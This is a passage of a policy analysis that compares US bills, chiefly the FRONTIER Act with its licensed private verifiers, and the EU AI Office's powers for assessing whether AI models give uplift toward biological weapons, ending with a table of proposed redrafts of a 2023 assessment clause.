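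Pannu would also divide the work, with the White House science office designing controls on biological data and the National Institutes of Health reviewing the safety of AI-designed agents. She supports a central office for biological data in the Energy Department and would have a single agency, such as the Commerce or health department, oversee DNA synthesis.

There is precedent for agencies working together on tests. CAISI's predecessor formed a taskforce in November 2024 with the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. In February 2026, four senators from both parties reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would create test facilities run by NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. MeriTalk reports that the bill would also write CAISI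 into law and make it easier for the government to hire AI specialists.

When several agencies share a duty, each can wait for the others to act. The law should name one official who signs the assessment by a fixed date, and give the other agencies deadlines for their contributions. If the assessment is mainly about what AI models can do, that official should probably be the head of CAISI, provided Congress also requires CAISI to publish. ASPR is the better choice if the assessment is mainly about how the country should prepare.

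### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a different answer in July 2026. Their *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have private organisations assess the largest AI companies under government licence. It would work as follows:

1. The Commerce Secretary appoints an Under Secretary for AI Security, who has 180 days to write the licensing rules.
2. An organisation that wants a licence submits a plan setting out its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary must find that it is independent of the AI industry, and can take advice from an expert panel on a particular risk, such as biological weapons.
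3. Each "very large" developer hires a licensed verifier. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.
4. The developer gives the verifier access to its staff, systems and unredacted records. The verifier's report has to describe any material limits on that access.
5. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the company's safeguards are adequate. It sends the report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.
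6. The company has 14 days to say what it will do about any problems, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
7. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary.

The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Violating an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day.

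According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an earlier draft of the bill would have had CAISI's director license the verifiers. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, would rather have CAISI develop methods that everyone could use and leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. This separation might make companies more willing to tell CAISI about problems.

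Supporters' best argument is that Congress would not have to choose the tests. King says technical standards written into law would soon become outdated, whereas verifiers could change their methods as models change. Private organisations could also pay salaries that government cannot. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed this approach, adds that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved inadequate in practice. OpenAI backs the provision on independent evaluators, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Bills in US Congress on AI and biological weapon threats*.

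### Conflicts of interest and late intervention

The developer would choose its verifier and pay the fees. Banks had a similar arrangement with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They paid the agencies to rate the complex mortgage securities they sold, and many of the ratings proved far too generous. King expects competition to reward good verifiers because no company wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But competition could also reward lenient verifiers, since a company might want one.

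The FRONTIER Act is firmer about conflicts of interest for auditors than for licensed verifiers. Companies would need an annual audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The bill bars auditors and companies from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. Licensed verifiers make the harder judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough, but the bill leaves their conflict rules to the Under Secretary.

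The threat of losing a licence would also be weaker in biology than Fathom suggests. Hackers may expose poor cybersecurity within months of a verifier approving it, but decades may pass without a biological attack, so a verifier that carelessly approves poor safeguards against biological weapons could have the same record as a careful one. Victims could not easily sue a careless verifier either, because the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Some protection is probably necessary, since few organisations could insure themselves against a pandemic.

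The Under Secretary could order a repeat assessment to check a verifier's findings. Using that power regularly, by having CAISI repeat a random sample of the biological tests, would do more to keep verifiers honest than waiting for a disaster to expose bad assessments. Commerce could also assign verifiers to companies instead of letting the companies choose. Whoever chooses, few qualified groups are independent of the developers.

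NetChoice, an industry trade group, raised the opposite concern, saying that the audits in the earlier draft could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The bill's standard is troubling because it requires a verifier, who is a private contractor, to decide whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, considering the probability and size of both. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability of a biological attack, with or without AI. Even with one, the contractor would have to weigh new medicines against possible deaths, which is a political judgement.

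The government might also use its strongest power too late, because the Secretary can suspend a model only if the catastrophic risk is "present or impending". A biological attack could take months to prepare, and officials may not know that anyone is preparing one. If the developer has released the model's weights, a suspension order cannot retrieve the copies. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

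Before that point, the verifier can recommend a fix, but the penalties mainly cover failures to hire a verifier, give access or file reports. They do not clearly cover a company that rejects the recommendation. However, the bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might close this gap, depending on how the Under Secretary writes them.

The timetable is also slow. A company would have to hire a verifier within a year of Commerce licensing the first one. If the rules took the full 180 days, that deadline would fall at least 18 months after enactment, and the first report could come six months later. Later reports would follow a schedule not tied to releases, so a company could launch a new model just after its verifier had reported.

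The bill may change before it gets a vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026) relayed a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, while the July text would have displaced state frontier-safety rules such as California's more broadly.

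### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers than any of the American candidates. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through the office.

The EU's AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these do not show whether the developer is complying with the AI Act, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The developer must provide access to the model through a software interface or other technical means, and this access can include the source code.

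The Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can fine developers that refuse access, supply misleading information or ignore these measures, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fines. A serious concern is a much lower bar than an imminent catastrophe, so European officials can act in cases that the FRONTIER Act would leave to the company and its verifier.

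Developers that signed the code of practice also send the office a safety report on each of their most capable models, normally by the day of release. The code asks these developers to give evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

The office does not approve models before they go on sale. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the rules. Biological AI models mostly fall outside the office's remit. It also has no intelligence service of its own, so it knows less than Homeland Security about who might misuse a model.

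### Scope, harm and evidence

Drafters can use computing power, revenue or capability to decide which models a mandate covers. Computing power is easy to measure, and developers know roughly how much they will use before they start training. However, King notes that the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though better methods may produce the same abilities with less computing. He suggests also covering any model that scores highly enough on benchmarks that the Commerce Department chooses and updates.

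The bill's revenue test leaves another gap. King points out that a company could spend well over $10 billion on research before selling anything, and so avoid the strictest duties. He would apply those duties to any company that meets either the revenue test or the spending test.

Computing power plus a benchmark test is a workable way to decide which general-purpose models to assess. For biological AI models, a list of capabilities of concern makes more sense. Who pays could then depend on the developer's revenue, so that a university with a worrying model gets a free government assessment and a large company pays for its own.

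The definition of harm needs to set a minimum scale and specify whether accidents, chemical weapons, and diseases of animals or crops count. The FRONTIER Act uses California's thresholds for casualties and property damage, and a livestock epidemic could pass the $1 billion damage threshold without killing anyone. The bill also copies California's exclusion of publicly available information.

The law should require several kinds of evidence without naming particular tests. Every assessment could start with a threat model and cheap tests of ability and refusals. If a model does well enough to cause concern, the assessor would then have to obtain evidence from studies with human participants or laboratory work, or explain why older studies still apply. The law should not let a company rely on a null result from a model two years older, or let an assessor declare a model dangerous because of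 one exam score.

### Timing, access and secrecy

A full assessment before release is most important for open-weight models. If a model stays on a company's own servers, the law could allow a limited release while slower studies continue. The assessor should have a deadline, because an understaffed office could otherwise delay a product for months.

Some changes after release should require a new assessment. The FRONTIER Act's examples include releasing the weights, letting customers fine-tune a model and adding a new feature. For biology, drafters should also list connecting a model to design software or laboratory robots, and removing biological filters for a large group of users. Refusal rates can shift within weeks, so safeguards need to be checked more often than the model's underlying ability.

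The law should state that assessors can use the model without its safeguards. The FRONTIER Act covers "systems" and any information a verifier reasonably needs. That probably includes a version without safeguards, but a company could dispute it. Assessors also need to test every way people access the model, because a company can overlook one. Anthropic's contractors, for example, worked without biological filters for 11 months.

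An assessor will accumulate information about failed safeguards, worrying designs and methods for getting past refusals, which somebody might steal. The most sensitive work should stay on secure computers at the developer or a national laboratory, accessible only to people who need the details. The FRONTIER Act would exempt verifiers' reports from freedom of information requests. That is sensible for the details, but it makes the rules on publication more important.

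### Publication, appeal and consequence

A public report should at least state the model and version, the date, the methods, the baseline, the conclusion and the assessor's confidence in it. None of this would help an attacker. The FRONTIER Act would let companies redact trade secrets and safety information from the published copy, but they would have to justify each kind of redaction. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to settle a complaint that a redaction was too broad.

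The assessor, not the company or the White House, should decide when to publish its report. A publication date fixed in law would make it harder for an administration to block a report, as the current administration did with CAISI's.

Companies need a way to challenge a finding that costs them money. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer facing an emergency order could get an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. The order would stay in force in the meantime unless the official or court reviewing it suspended it. For a finding with no legal effect, a published reply from the company would be enough.

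Normally nobody would appeal a finding that a model is safe, although wrongly clearing a dangerous model could be much worse than wrongly flagging a safe one. Congress could require the assessor's report to include dissents from its own specialists. It could also let another agency request a second assessment.

The consequences of an assessment should increase in steps. A worrying score could lead to more tests. Strong evidence of uplift could lead to specified safeguards, and failure to add them could lead to limits on who can use the model. Suspension would come last. If officials could only publish results or suspend the model, they would probably hesitate for too long.

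### Reworking the 2023 clause

Under the 2023 bill, ASPR would assess whether AI "can be used intentionally or unintentionally" to develop new pathogens, viruses, bioweapons or chemical weapons. The table shows what one possible redraft would add or change. Choices are technical if specialists could largely settle them with evidence, and political if they depend on what people value, who should have power or who should pay.

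| Question | What the redraft would add or change | Type of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Cover both general-purpose and biological AI models, including those from universities | **Political** |
| Which models? | Choose which ones to examine from a list of worrying capabilities, revised every six months | Technical |
| Which harms? | Cover deliberate attacks, and leave accidents to a separate biosafety review | **Political** |
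| Which harms? | Leave chemical weapons to a separate assessment | **Political** |
| Which harms? | Consider only attacks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people | **Political** |
| Which harms? | Make clear that known pathogens count as well as new ones | Technical |
| By what method? | Say who might attack, by what steps, and where AI would help | Technical |
| By what method? | Compare each model with the internet alone and with models people can already use | Technical |
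| By what method? | Test models with and without safeguards, and seek evidence from people or laboratories before concluding that a model gives serious help | Technical |
| By whom? | Have ASPR sign the assessment, with CAISI testing models and Homeland Security estimating how many people might attack | **Political** |
| By whom? | Oblige developers to give access, including to versions without safeguards | **Political** |
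| By whom? | Provide a separate budget for the work | **Political** |
| How often? | Produce a full assessment every year, with an update after any major change in what models can do | Technical |
| How often? | Require the most capable models to wait for an assessment before release | **Political** |
| With what consequence? | Publish the main findings by a fixed date, with a classified annex | **Political** |
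| With what consequence? | Say how large an increase in risk calls for action | **Political** |
| With what consequence? | Require stronger safeguards when a model passes that level, with a right of appeal | **Political** |

Some choices in the mandate are only partly technical. Yearly assessment makes technical sense because models change quickly, but someone also has to pay for it. Specialists can help legislators choose a casualty figure by estimating how many attacks of different sizes a model might make possible, but legislators still have to decide how many casualties are enough to justify a new duty on companies.

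The original clause names ASPR as the assessor, covers chemical weapons and may cover accidents, so the redraft would narrow it on the last two. The original leaves most of the other choices open. That is defensible for the technical choices, because ASPR could ask CAISI and the national laboratories for help and change its methods later, but much less so for the political ones. If Congress does not say how much extra risk is too much, an ASPR official, a company or a paid verifier will decide, probably without saying so.

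Congress could leave the most contentious additions, such as requiring an assessment before a model's release, to a later bill. A publication date and a separate budget would be much easier to agree on, and with those and voluntary access to models, ASPR could start work. But if a company refused access, ASPR could do little more than note the refusal in its report.
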